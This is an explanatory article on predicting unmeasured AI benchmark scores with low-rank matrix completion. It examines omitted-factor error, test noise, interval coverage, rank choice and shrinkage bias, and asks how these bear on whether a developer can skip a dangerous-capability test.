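# Predicting Unmeasured AI Benchmark Scores with Low-Rank Models, and Whether Their Intervals Can Be Trusted

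## The problem: a mostly empty table of models and benchmarks

Developers and outside evaluators measure an AI model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. There are hundreds of benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, scientific knowledge, the use of software tools and dangerous skills such as cyberattack. Nobody runs every model on all of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) write in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Researchers have therefore begun to predict missing scores from the measured ones.

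In a typical case, a developer has run five benchmarks on a new model, and its safety policy requires extra safeguards if the model reaches a certain score on a sixth, such as a test of cyberattack skill. The developer can run the sixth test, or can predict the score with a range of error and skip the test if the whole range lies below the threshold. Skipping is only sensible if the range is reliable for that model on that test.

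Predictions start from the score matrix, a table with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. Most of its cells are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and filled 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23.3%.

Filling the gaps is possible because scores on different benchmarks are correlated. The research group Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. Some of that correlation arises because models improve over time. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test, so, as Epoch AI points out, benchmarks with results from many years correlate strongly whether or not they measure the same skill. That part of the correlation is little help in telling apart two models released in the same month.

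### Recovering one missing score by hand

Suppose three models differ only in overall ability. Model A has level 1, model B has level 1.5 and model C has level 2. Each benchmark has a weight for how strongly its scores depend on ability: 20 for science, 30 for coding and 40 for cyberattack. A model's score on a benchmark is its level times the benchmark's weight.

| | Science | Coding | Cyberattack |
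|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Model B | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Model C | 40 | 60 | ? |

Nobody has run model C on the cyberattack test. C scored twice as high as A on both science and coding, so its missing score should be twice A's 40, which is 80. Comparing C with B gives the same answer, because C scored four thirds of B's result on both science and coding, and four thirds of B's 60 on the cyberattack test is 80.

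Overall ability is a factor here, meaning a hidden dimension on which each model has a level and each benchmark a weight. The rank of a table is the smallest number of factors whose products reproduce it exactly, so this table has rank one. A table is low-rank when its rank is small compared with its size. Matrix completion estimates missing entries from the observed ones, here by assuming low rank. Under that assumption, a table with *m* rows, *n* columns and rank *r* takes only *r*(*m* + *n* − *r*) numbers to describe, instead of *mn*. For 84 models, 133 benchmarks and two factors, that makes 430 numbers, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos had 2,604 scores to estimate them from.

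### What a second factor does

Suppose the models also differ in a second way, a lean towards hacking at the expense of ordinary coding. B and C each have one unit of this lean, and A has none. One unit lowers the coding score by 6 points and raises the cyberattack score by 6.

| | Science | Coding | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Model B | 30 | 39 | 66 |
| Model C | 40 | 54 | ? (true value 86) |

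With one factor, the estimate of C's missing score now depends on which model and benchmark are used. Scaling by science scores gives 80 from A and 88 from B, and scaling by coding scores gives 72 and 91. Two factors give a single answer. C's row is half of A's row plus all of B's (half of 20 plus 30 is 40, and half of 30 plus 39 is 54), so the missing score is half of 40 plus 66, or 86, which is correct. But the two-factor answer is more sensitive to an error in C's science score. If that score had been 2 points too high, the two-factor answer would have risen by 7 points, while the one-factor estimate from A's science score would have risen by only 4.

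The second factor could be recovered because B had it too. Suppose that in the first table, only C had been trained to write exploits, which added 15 points to its cyberattack score and nothing elsewhere. The true value would then be 95. The eight observed scores would be unchanged and would still fit one factor perfectly, so the arithmetic would still give 80. Allowing a second factor would not help. B's row is one and a half times A's, so two factors can reproduce the table with any number in the gap. The 15-point miss is omitted-factor error, the error left when models differ in ways that the few fitted factors don't capture, and it cannot be detected from the observed scores.

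*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, a table of zeros with a single 1 in the corner. The table has rank one, but anyone who had not seen the corner entry would predict a zero there. The mathematical guarantees for matrix completion exclude such tables by requiring each factor to spread over many rows and columns. They also require the observed entries to be scattered, because the bottom half of a table cannot be predicted if all the observed entries are in the top half.

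### Singular values, and why a small factor can matter

The standard way to split a table into factors is the singular value decomposition, which orders them from largest to smallest. The size of each factor is its singular value, and the number of singular values above zero is the table's rank. The first table above, completed with 80, has one singular value of 145 and two of zero. If the corner entry is 95 instead, the singular values are about 153.7, 6.3 and zero.

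Analysts usually subtract each benchmark's average from its scores, then report the square of each of these numbers as a share of the total, called the variation explained. In the table with the hidden exploit training, the first factor explains 99.5% of the variation, but the one-factor prediction for the missing cell is still 15 points off.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar pattern in real scores. In blocks of their table with no gaps, one factor explained 78 to 90% of the variation and two factors explained 91 to 98%. The blocks were small, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on thirteen. Even in a larger block, explaining most of the variation overall would not guarantee that the factors fit any one score well.

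### Test noise

Real scores also contain chance. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Noisy Matrix Completion*, write the usual statistical model as

*M*<sub>ij</sub> = *M\**<sub>ij</sub> + *E*<sub>ij</sub>

where *M*<sub>ij</sub> is the observed score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, *M\**<sub>ij</sub> is the low-rank value, and *E*<sub>ij</sub> is noise that averages zero. (Fitting *M\** usually adds shrinkage bias, a pull of the estimates towards zero or an average.)

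*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score on *n* independent questions marked right or wrong as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the share correct. A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. On 1,000 questions the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Questions that come in groups, such as several about the same passage, carry less information than the same number of independent questions. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Even on a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise (*evalci*, 2026).

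The equation describes benchmark noise poorly in two ways. First, Chen and colleagues assume the same noise level in every cell, but noise depends on the number of questions. The coding test HumanEval has 164 and the mathematics test MATH has 5,000, so at equal scores the standard error is more than five times larger on HumanEval. Second, some errors do not average out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs can shift a score by 1 to 3 points, while a different harness (the software that poses the questions and marks the answers) can shift it by more than 5. If a developer always uses a favourable harness, a model's whole row of scores shifts, and a low-rank fit will count that shift as ability.

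### What an interval can be about

The confidence interval that Chen and colleagues construct is a range for the low-rank value *M\**, the score predicted from the factors alone, without noise. A prediction interval is instead a range for the score that running the benchmark would return, including noise.

The difference between a confidence interval and a prediction interval can change a decision. Suppose the predicted score is 55, the threshold is 60, and the low-rank value has a standard error of 3 points. The 90% confidence interval is 50.1 to 59.9, just below the threshold. If the benchmark has 100 questions, test noise adds a standard error of about 5, and the combined standard error is √(3² + 5²) = 5.8. The 90% prediction interval is then 45.4 to 64.6. If the errors are normally distributed, the test has about a one in five chance of returning 60 or more. Someone who read the confidence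 interval as a forecast of the test result would be far too confident in skipping the test. Neither interval accounts for omitted factors.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2023), in *Conformalized matrix completion*, give a more basic reason for putting intervals around the observable entry *M*. They argue that there is no meaningful underlying value to estimate unless the low-rank assumption holds.

"The score a test would return" can mean accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions or on the broader population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency, separates the two in its *New Report* of February 2026. The estimate for the broader population has a wider interval because it also depends on which questions happened to get into the benchmark. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two thirds of the variance comes from the model answering the same question differently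 on different runs. The standard error would then be about 4.1 points for a rerun of the same 100 questions, against 5 for 100 new ones.

A safety policy is ultimately about a third thing, the model's capability in use, which is what it could do for a determined person with good tools and time to retry. An interval computed from a score matrix does not give a range for that capability, and even a perfect prediction of the sixth score would not close the gap between benchmark performance and results in deployment. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats benchmark scores as indirect signs of capabilities, and its factor models give each benchmark its own error term for the part of the score that general ability does not explain. Princeton researchers who ran 14 frontier models through more than 500 benchmark runs wrote in *NIST benchmark reliability*,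 a comment to the agency, that their preliminary results agree with field reports of such a gap.

### Coverage on average and coverage for one entry

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, so 90% intervals should reach 90% coverage. Measured coverage depends heavily on which cases one counts.

Gui and colleagues define average coverage as the fraction of missing entries whose intervals contain the true score. Their method keeps the expected value of this fraction at or above a chosen level. The table of 84 models has 8,568 missing entries, about 102 per model. At 90% average coverage, about 857 intervals can miss the true score, and these misses can be anywhere in the table. If every interval for the eight most capable models missed and all the others held, average coverage would still be above 90%.

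Entry-specific coverage is how often the interval for a single cell would contain that cell's value if the whole exercise were repeated many times, with fresh noise and a fresh pattern of gaps. Chen and colleagues measured it on artificial tables of 1,000 by 1,000 entries, built to satisfy every assumption of the method. In their hardest setting, with five factors and 20% of entries observed, intervals meant to reach 95% coverage averaged 92.3% across entries, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Estimating each entry's coverage from 200 repetitions would by itself produce a spread of about 1.9 points, so the real differences between entries were small.

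Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, state that exact coverage guarantees for a given individual, such as a single score in the table, are impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), a method that gives such a guarantee without assumptions has to return infinitely wide intervals whenever the cases differ in continuous measurements. For example, if the exploit-trained model's missing score could be anything, only an interval containing every possible score is certain to cover it. The low-rank assumption makes it possible to give useful intervals for particular entries, but they fail if the assumption does. Gui and colleagues drop that assumption and guarantee coverage only on average, which still requires a good estimate of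 each score's chance of appearing in the table.

Nobody can directly check the coverage of intervals for unmeasured scores, because there are no measured values to compare them with. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) therefore reveals between one and fifteen of a model's known scores and predicts the other known ones. These held-out scores are a fair substitute for the missing ones only if the reasons a score went unreported have nothing to do with its value.

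### What a safety decision asks for

In the opening example, a prediction that is too low is much worse than one that is too high, because the developer releases a model with a dangerous skill without the safeguards rather than running a test it could have skipped. The developer therefore needs to know the chance that the true score is at or above the threshold when the interval lies below it. Ordinary coverage counts misses in both directions together, so the 10% of cases that a 90% interval misses may be split evenly between the two sides or may all have true scores above the interval.

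We can learn little about this from typical accuracy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used five probe benchmarks, which are run on a model to predict its other scores, and recovered the rest of their table with a median absolute error of 3.93 points. Half the errors are larger than that, and the median counts the five measured scores as predictions with zero error.

The decision also concerns the newest and strongest models, because they might be the first to cross a threshold. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that higher-scoring models in their table were easier to predict than lower-scoring ones. But they warn that their method cannot reliably predict a model whose pattern of scores is not close to that of any other model in the table, and that the two-factor structure in their May 2026 snapshot may not hold for later releases. A model that is stronger than its predecessors, or whose developer trained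 it in a new way, is the most likely to have such an unusual pattern and to depend on a factor that is absent from the earlier rows.

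## Building the table and choosing the number of factors

Someone has to choose which scores go into the table before fitting a low-rank model to it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recorded a web address for every score in theirs, so outsiders can check those choices.

### Collecting the scores

The researchers started from a few widely discussed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each one they gathered every score in the developer's announcement, system card (a report on testing and safety), technical report and download page. These documents usually compare a new model with several competitors, so they looked up those models too, and continued until no new ones appeared. They then filled gaps from six public leaderboards. By May 2026 the table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 4,493 of its 59,408 cells, or 7.6%.

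Sources sometimes gave different scores for the same cell. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ranked the types of source (announcement first, then system card, technical report, download page and leaderboard) and kept the score from the highest-ranked source, or the most recent score if sources tied. For example, their sample record for GPT-5.2 uses the 100% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest from OpenAI's announcement and stores the 99% from a model card as an alternative. This rule is consistent, but it places developers' figures above independent ones, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that developers' figures may be optimistic.

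The paper gives conflicting figures for how many scores come from the model's own developer. According to its description of the data collection, roughly half come from other sources, but according to a chart caption, roughly four in five come from the developer's own materials. The second figure may count any developer's documents, including a rival's announcement that lists the model for comparison. Neither figure is safe to use until someone counts the recorded source addresses.

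Zeng and Papailiopoulos also kept scores from different test harnesses, because requiring a single controlled setting would have left too few to analyse. Their predictions therefore estimate the scores that would appear in the public record, and a careful rerun under one setting might give different results. Changing the harness can move a score by more than 4.6 points, their predictor's median absolute error on held-out scores. A developer who compares a prediction with a safety threshold needs to know which harness the threshold is based on. The released data help a little, since each record includes the harness, reasoning effort and tool use where known.

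### One row per model and one column per benchmark

Many models can run at several levels of reasoning effort, with different scores at each. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one row per model, usually at the setting the developer promotes. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index condenses scores on 59 benchmarks into a single ability score for each of 264 models. It instead uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings, to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

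Epoch's rule is better suited to a question about dangerous skills, because someone who wanted to misuse a model would pick the strongest setting. But the resulting row may combine scores that no single setting would produce together, and the rule favours lucky runs. If two settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 4 points, keeping the higher score adds about 2.3 points on average.

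If a table contains two versions of the same benchmark, a predictor can infer one score from the other, and the table will look low-rank because it measures the same thing twice. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged such versions into one column per family and merged duplicate models too, which left 181 models, 304 benchmarks and 4,177 scores.

The final table still has many closely related benchmarks. It has separate columns for Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions), its text-only part, and the same exam with tools. It also includes the AIME contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and both MATH and MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH questions. Two parts of LongFact, a test of how often models make up facts, correlate at 0.997. Another column, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is a composite of other benchmarks. Predicting a hidden score from closely related benchmarks is much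 easier than predicting a cyberattack score from science and coding scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every benchmark that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more, prediction errors rose.

### Dropping the emptiest rows and columns

The merged table was still only 7.6% filled. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore required at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark, and repeated the filter until nothing changed, because dropping a benchmark can leave a model short of its minimum. That produced the 84-by-133 table. They also tried other limits:

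| Minimum per model | Minimum per benchmark | Models × benchmarks | Scores | Filled | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 181 × 304 | 4,177 | 7.6% | 4.92 |
| 15 | 8 | 84 × 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% | 4.63 |
| 15 | 12 | 61 × 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% | 3.92 |
| 15 | 16 | 53 × 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% | 3.83 |
| 20 | 12 | 41 × 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% | 3.91 |

Each error in the table covers only the scores that its filter kept, so stricter filters look more accurate partly because they discard the scores that are hardest to predict. Those scores tend to belong to new models and specialised tests, which a safety decision is likely to involve. The 84-by-133 table includes CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, but it would not include a test that a developer runs privately and never reports.

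The table is getting sparser as the field grows. By 26 August 2026 the raw table had 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores, so it was 4.3% filled. The same filter then gave a 129 by 253 table that was 15.0% filled, down from 23.3% in May.

### The evidence for two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the number of factors, or rank, mainly by hiding known scores and comparing how well several ranks predicted them. They used Soft-Impute, a standard method that fills the gaps in the table with guesses, replaces the guesses with values computed from the filled table's largest few factors, and repeats until the values barely change. The median percentage error was lowest at rank two and rose at higher ranks, both on raw scores and on a scale that spreads out scores near 0 and 100.

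Copying could have produced this result, because a model's hidden score is easy to guess if the table contains a closely related model released a month earlier. To test this, they removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one separately from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank two was still best on the transformed scale, while ranks one, two and three were about equally good on raw scores. This is decent evidence against copying, but 17 models are too few to distinguish neighbouring ranks well.

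There are other reasons to be cautious in interpreting the choice of two factors. BenchPress, the final predictor, describes each model by three numbers, an overall offset and its levels on two factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took the rank from Soft-Impute and did not retune it for BenchPress. The best rank depends on the method as well as the table. In their comparison, non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative levels or weights, did best with one factor, and probabilistic matrix factorisation did best with three or five, although both were less accurate than BenchPress.

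The median error also barely reflects skills that affect few scores. Suppose a third factor matters for only 5% of the scores, and leaving it out puts those predictions off by 15 points. Adding it would hardly change the median error over the whole table, even if it corrected all those errors.

Their second piece of evidence is the high share of variation that two factors explain in the blocks with no gaps. The trouble is the size of the blocks:

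| Block | Scores | Highest possible rank | Explained by one factor | Explained by two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 models × 4 benchmarks | 168 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 11 models × 7 benchmarks | 77 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 7 models × 10 benchmarks | 70 | 6 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 6 models × 13 benchmarks | 78 | 5 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Subtracting each benchmark's average makes every column sum to zero, so the last model's row follows from the others. A table of six models then has a rank of at most five, however many abilities the models differ in. The two largest of five factors must explain at least 40% of the variation in any data, and in random numbers they usually explain a good deal more. The observed 96% is well above that, so the benchmarks in the block are correlated. But a block with six models cannot reveal eight factors, and none of the four blocks provides much evidence about the other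 120 or so benchmarks.

Strong correlations between pairs of benchmarks have a similar weakness. For 127 of 132 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found another that correlated with it at 0.85 or more, in either direction. Some pairs shared only five models. With five models, about 7% of unrelated pairs would pass 0.85 by chance, so the best match among many candidates will often look strong. In one of their examples, GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with the web-search test WideSearch, based on five strong models.

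The first factor is general ability. It raises scores on all 133 benchmarks and ranks the models much as their average scores do. The second factor has long-context and coding tests at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. CyberGym is among the five benchmarks furthest towards the search-and-mathematics end, so predicting its score from general ability alone would ignore the second factor, which matters for this benchmark.

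The second factor's meaning is less clear than this description suggests. The coding tests at one end are mostly older, and the other end includes two mathematics contests from 2026, so the factor may partly reflect when developers ran the tests. Four of the five models at the coding end are versions of Claude. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research that connects the second factor to how much training a model had on the kind of task being tested.

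### Why a sparse table favours few factors

Held-out error shows which rank predicts best from the available scores. This rank can be much lower than the number of ways in which models differ.

Suppose a further factor is real, and its contribution to scores on some benchmark has a standard deviation of *w* points across models. Leaving it out adds *w*² to the average squared error. Including it means estimating the benchmark's weight on that factor from the *n* models with a score there. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of σ points, the error in the estimated weight adds about σ²/*n* to the average squared error. The factor therefore improves predictions only if

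*w* > σ/√*n*

With noise of 5 points and eight scores, the minimum in the filtered table, the factor has to be worth more than 1.8 points. With 800 scores, the threshold falls to 0.18 points. Both thresholds are underestimates, because the calculation assumes that each model's level on the factor is already known.

A skill that adds 15 points to one model in 84 and nothing to the rest has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. By this rule, leaving it out gives the best average accuracy. That is reasonable for filling in a leaderboard, but for a safety decision the one model with the extra skill may be the only one that matters.

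Sparse data limited the analysis in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026), which used an earlier version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table with 83 models, 49 benchmarks and about a third of the cells filled. The estimated correlations implied that five chosen benchmarks would explain 76% of the variation in the other scores, but predictions for held-out models were slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average.

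### Counts from other tables

Earlier searches for factors in benchmark scores had varying results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recount that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues used a small set of factors to predict selected skills. Their second factor emphasised mathematics and coding, and their third mainly reflected programming.

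Smola counted how many principal components are needed to explain 90% of the variance in three larger tables. Principal components are the factors that a decomposition extracts from the data, including its noise. Two were enough for 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Six were needed for 263 text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, on 56 tasks. Eight were needed for 118 models on 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards. The pooled table is the most similar of the three to Zeng and Papailiopoulos's because it mixes many kinds of test, while MMLU's subjects all share one format.

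But needing eight components does not necessarily mean there are eight abilities. Suppose a single ability determines scores on all 114 benchmarks, except for noise that lowers the correlation between every pair to 0.85. The first component then explains 85.1% of the variance. The other 113 contain only noise and explain 0.13% each, so it takes 38 components to reach 90%. A count based on a fixed share of variance can be too high in a wide, noisy table and too low in a tiny block.

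Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues also arrive at eight in *Certifiable Evaluation*, which develops formal guarantees for predicted scores. Their eight is the effective rank of a table of 157 models and 86 tasks. The match with Smola's eight may be a coincidence, because effective rank has several definitions. One of them, the stable rank, divides the total variation by the variation the largest factor accounts for. For Zeng and Papailiopoulos's block of 11 models and seven benchmarks, the stable rank is 1.28, although two factors are needed to reach 90%.

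Epoch AI's index instead uses one scale for everything. Epoch AI supports this choice by showing that benchmarks agree nearly as well across subjects as within them, with a median rank correlation of 0.68 across subjects and 0.79 within them. The index's correlation with the benchmarks it summarises has a median of 0.90 but ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, so for at least one benchmark the index is a fairly weak predictor of a model's score. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Epoch's Greg Burnham analysed the index's data in 2025 and found a second dimension that separated models by developer.

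*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. It tests six possible factor structures on the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. It favours a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, seven in all. On held-out answers this structure scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.90 for a general factor alone. Letting the benchmark factors also correlate with one another matched the correlations in the data more closely but scored only 0.77 on held-out answers, a clear case of overfitting. Six unrelated factors with no general one also scored 0.95 but matched the correlations worst, so held-out scores alone could not have separated this structure from the favoured one.

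Their sample of 4,000 models is effectively smaller than it sounds, because many are modified copies of a few base models. Still, the structure they favour would explain why the factor counts differ. A factor that affects only one benchmark doesn't help fill gaps, because scores on other benchmarks contain no information about it. Such a factor is also hard to distinguish from noise when the table has only one score per model on each benchmark. So a general factor and perhaps one or two others can predict best, even if every benchmark also measures something of its own.

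### Choosing a rank

For a decision about one model and one test, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Hide scores in the pattern in which they will be missing. If the developer has five scores and wants a sixth, take past models, show only those five scores for each, and predict the sixth. Hiding scattered cells is an easier exercise, because it leaves close relatives of the hidden score in view.
2. Fit several ranks, starting from zero (averages and offsets only), with the predictor that will make the final prediction. Retune the fitting penalty at each rank, since a strong penalty can suppress a factor that the rank allows. Five scores cannot determine a new model's levels on eight factors without help from the penalty.
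3. Compare the errors on the sixth benchmark itself as well as over the whole table, and look at the largest underestimates as well as the median.
4. Repeat the comparison on random resamples of whole models, or better, of whole families of related models. Treat ranks as tied if the difference between them is small compared with its variation across resamples.
5. Report the prediction under every tied rank and under the next rank up.

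The last step is needed because the data will often not single out one rank, as happened with Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 17 newest models on raw scores. Suppose the safety threshold is 60, and one factor predicts a cyberattack score of 51, two predict 55 and three predict 63. If all three ranks did about equally well on held-out scores, there is no good reason to report only the 55. An interval computed at rank two would not show the disagreement, because it is calculated as if the rank were known. Since the predictions fall on both sides of the threshold, the developer should run the test. Predictions below 60 at all three ranks would have been some reassurance, though they would not rule out omitted-factor error.

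## Fitting the table and the bias that fitting adds

After building the table and choosing a rank, the analyst estimates the models' levels and the benchmarks' weights. The standard methods minimise the squared errors on the observed scores plus a penalty on large levels and weights. The penalty makes predictions more accurate overall, but it also pulls them towards the average, so predictions for an unusually strong model tend to be too low.

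### Two estimators that nearly agree

Chen and colleagues start from the two most widely used estimators. The first searches for the complete table *Z* that minimises

½ Σ (*Z*<sub>ij</sub> − *M*<sub>ij</sub>)² + λ‖*Z*‖<sub>\*</sub>

The sum covers only the observed cells. The term ‖*Z*‖<sub>\*</sub> is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of *Z*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising the rank directly would take too long to compute on a large table. The nuclear norm is a workable substitute because penalising it sets small singular values to zero, which lowers the rank.

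The second estimator fixes the number of factors in advance. It writes the table as a product of two smaller ones, *X* for the models' levels and *Y* for the benchmarks' weights, and minimises

½ Σ ((*XY*<sup>T</sup>)<sub>ij</sub> − *M*<sub>ij</sub>)² + (λ/2)(‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖²)

where ‖*X*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *X*.

The two penalties are closely related. Take a table with a single cell, whose value is 12. We can write it as 12 × 1, 6 × 2 or √12 × √12, and half the sum of the two squares is then 72.5, 20 or 12. The balanced split gives the smallest possible penalty, 12, which is also the table's singular value. The same is true of every factor in a larger table, so the second estimator is the first with a cap on the number of factors. Chen and colleagues report that the two fits are almost identical for a suitable λ.

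Analysts often fit the second estimator by alternating least squares (ALS). They hold the weights fixed and solve for the levels, then hold the levels fixed and solve for the weights, and repeat until little changes. Each step is a regression with an exact solution. With one factor, the level of model *i* is

*x*<sub>i</sub> = Σ *y*<sub>j</sub>*M*<sub>ij</sub> / (Σ *y*<sub>j</sub>² + λ)

where both sums run over the benchmarks that the model has taken. Model C in the first worked example scored 40 on science, which has a weight of 20, and 60 on coding, which has a weight of 30. Without a penalty its level is 2,600/1,300 = 2, and its predicted cyberattack score is the correct 80. With λ = 100 and the same weights, the level is 2,600/1,400 = 1.86 and the prediction is 74. The two scores contained no noise, so the whole 6-point drop comes from the penalty.

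### Why fitting needs a penalty

With λ = 0, the first estimator cannot fill gaps, because any table that copies the observed scores has zero error, whatever numbers are in the empty cells. Capping the number of factors helps, but often not enough. If a benchmark has two observed scores and two weights to estimate, the weights can fit both scores exactly, including their noise, and still predict every other model's score badly.

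Noise also creates factors of its own. Suppose an *n* by *n* table has noise with standard deviation σ and a share *p* of its cells observed. After allowing for the missing cells, noise alone produces singular values of up to about 2σ√(*n*/*p*). In their simulations, Chen and colleagues used λ = 2.5σ√(*np*), which subtracts 2.5σ√(*n*/*p*) from every singular value, enough to eliminate the noise factors. The real factors shrink by the same amount, which was about 18% of each one in the noisier simulations with 20% of entries observed.

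### How far the estimates shrink

Take a single factor with true singular value *d\**, and ignore noise. If every cell is observed, the fitted value *d* minimises

½(*d* − *d\**)² + λ*d*

The slope of this expression is zero at *d* = *d\** − λ, so the fit is too small by λ. If only a share *p* of the cells is observed, at random, the squared errors add up to about *p* times as much, but the penalty is unchanged. The fit now minimises

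½*p*(*d* − *d\**)² + λ*d*

The slope is *p*(*d* − *d\**) + λ, which is zero at

*d* = *d\** − λ/*p*

If λ/*p* is larger than *d\**, the fitted value is zero and the factor disappears.

Suppose 20 models have taken some of 20 benchmarks, and we record each score as a number of standard deviations from the benchmark's average. One factor whose entries are typically one standard deviation in size has a singular value of 20. With λ = 1 and *p* = 0.25, the fit reduces this to 20 − 4 = 16, so every entry shrinks by a fifth. If one standard deviation is 10 points, the fit places a model that is really 15 points above average only 12 points above.

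Fitting lowers the predicted score of a model 5 points above average by 1 point and leaves an average model's score unchanged. The strongest models therefore lose the most, while weak models get predictions that are too high. If the average is 50 and the safety threshold is 63, a model with a true score of 65 gets a prediction of 62, which is below the threshold.

Models with few scores are pulled further toward the average. Under the ALS formula, a model keeps a fraction of its distance from the average equal to the sum of its squared weights divided by that sum plus λ. The sum grows with every benchmark the model takes. In the example, λ is 1 and the squared weights average 0.8, so a model with five scores keeps 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of its distance. A model with two scores keeps 1.6/(1.6 + 1), or 62%, which would place the strong model about 9 points above average instead of 15. New models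 often have few scores.

Small factors also lose a larger share of their size than big ones. A second factor with a singular value of 5 would fall to 1, a loss of 80%. If skill at cyberattack depends mostly on that factor, the models' fitted scores for that skill will be nearly equal.

The amount of shrinkage depends heavily on the method. Zeng and Papailiopoulos fit BenchPress with λ = 0.1 on a table that is 23.3% filled, so λ/*p* is about 0.43. In a standardised 84 by 133 table, a factor that explains a tenth of the variation has a singular value of about 33 and would lose only about 1% of it. For the plain nuclear-norm estimator, their tuning procedure most often selected λ = 5, which would shrink the same factor by nearly two thirds. These figures are rough because the rule assumes that the gaps are random.

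Held-out accuracy is a poor measure of shrinkage. In the August 2026 version of the table, raising BenchPress's λ from 0.1 to 1 increased the shrinkage about tenfold but raised the median error only from 4.43 to 4.65 points. An analyst who cares about exceptional models should check the errors on those models separately. Since λ and *p* are known, the analyst can also add λ/*p* back to each fitted singular value, which is the idea behind debiased estimators.

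### Offsets for models and benchmarks

BenchPress limits the harm from shrinkage by leaving averages out of the penalty. Its method is called Bias ALS, where "bias" means an offset and has nothing to do with shrinkage bias. The prediction for a model on a benchmark is

overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + factor correction

A model's offset is its average observed score minus the average of all observed scores, and a benchmark's offset is calculated the same way. ALS then fits the factors to what the offsets leave unexplained, shrinking the factors but not the offsets.

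Suppose that 12 of the strong model's 15 points reflect general strength across all tests, and the other 3 reflect extra strength on this kind of test. With offsets, only the 3 points shrink by one fifth, so the model is placed 14.4 points above average instead of 12.

The offset has two weaknesses. First, a model's average depends on which benchmarks it has taken. BenchPress standardises each benchmark's scores, so it compares a model with the others that took the same test. If a frontier model has mostly taken new, hard benchmarks that only other frontier models have taken, its standardised scores will be close to average and its offset close to zero. The penalised factors then have to account for its strength. Second, the offset is a single number for the whole row, so it helps little when a model is exceptional at only one thing.

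### Shrinkage is easier to fix than a missing factor

In the first section, model C had secret training in writing exploits. Its true cyberattack score was 95, but its other scores implied 80. If a fit without offsets shrank that 80 by a fifth, it would predict 64. Correcting the shrinkage would bring the prediction back to 80, which is still 15 points too low. Those 15 points are omitted-factor error, which no adjustment to the fitted factor can remove.

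Shrinkage bias has a known cause and a predictable direction, and it falls as λ falls or as more of the table is filled in. Omitted-factor error can make a prediction too high or too low (a hidden weakness would make it too high), and it remains even if λ is zero. The two can overlap when λ/*p* is larger than a real factor's singular value, because the penalty then deletes that factor, and adding λ/*p* back to the remaining factors does not restore it.

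### The logit transform

A score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, but a sum of offsets and factors can. Models also bunch up near the top of easy benchmarks and near the bottom of hard ones, so a gap of 3 points can mean more there than in the middle. BenchPress therefore converts a percentage score *s* to its logit,

log(*s*/(100 − *s*))

The logit transform turns 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2 and 99% into 4.6. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% is the same step as going from 90% to 93.1%. On the scores used to tune the methods, the transform lowered the median error of Bias ALS from 5.95 points with raw scores to 5.20.

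An error of a given size on the logit scale covers very different ranges of scores:

| Logit range | Score range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ± 0.5 | 38% to 62% | 24 points |
| 3 ± 0.5 | 92% to 97% | 5 points |

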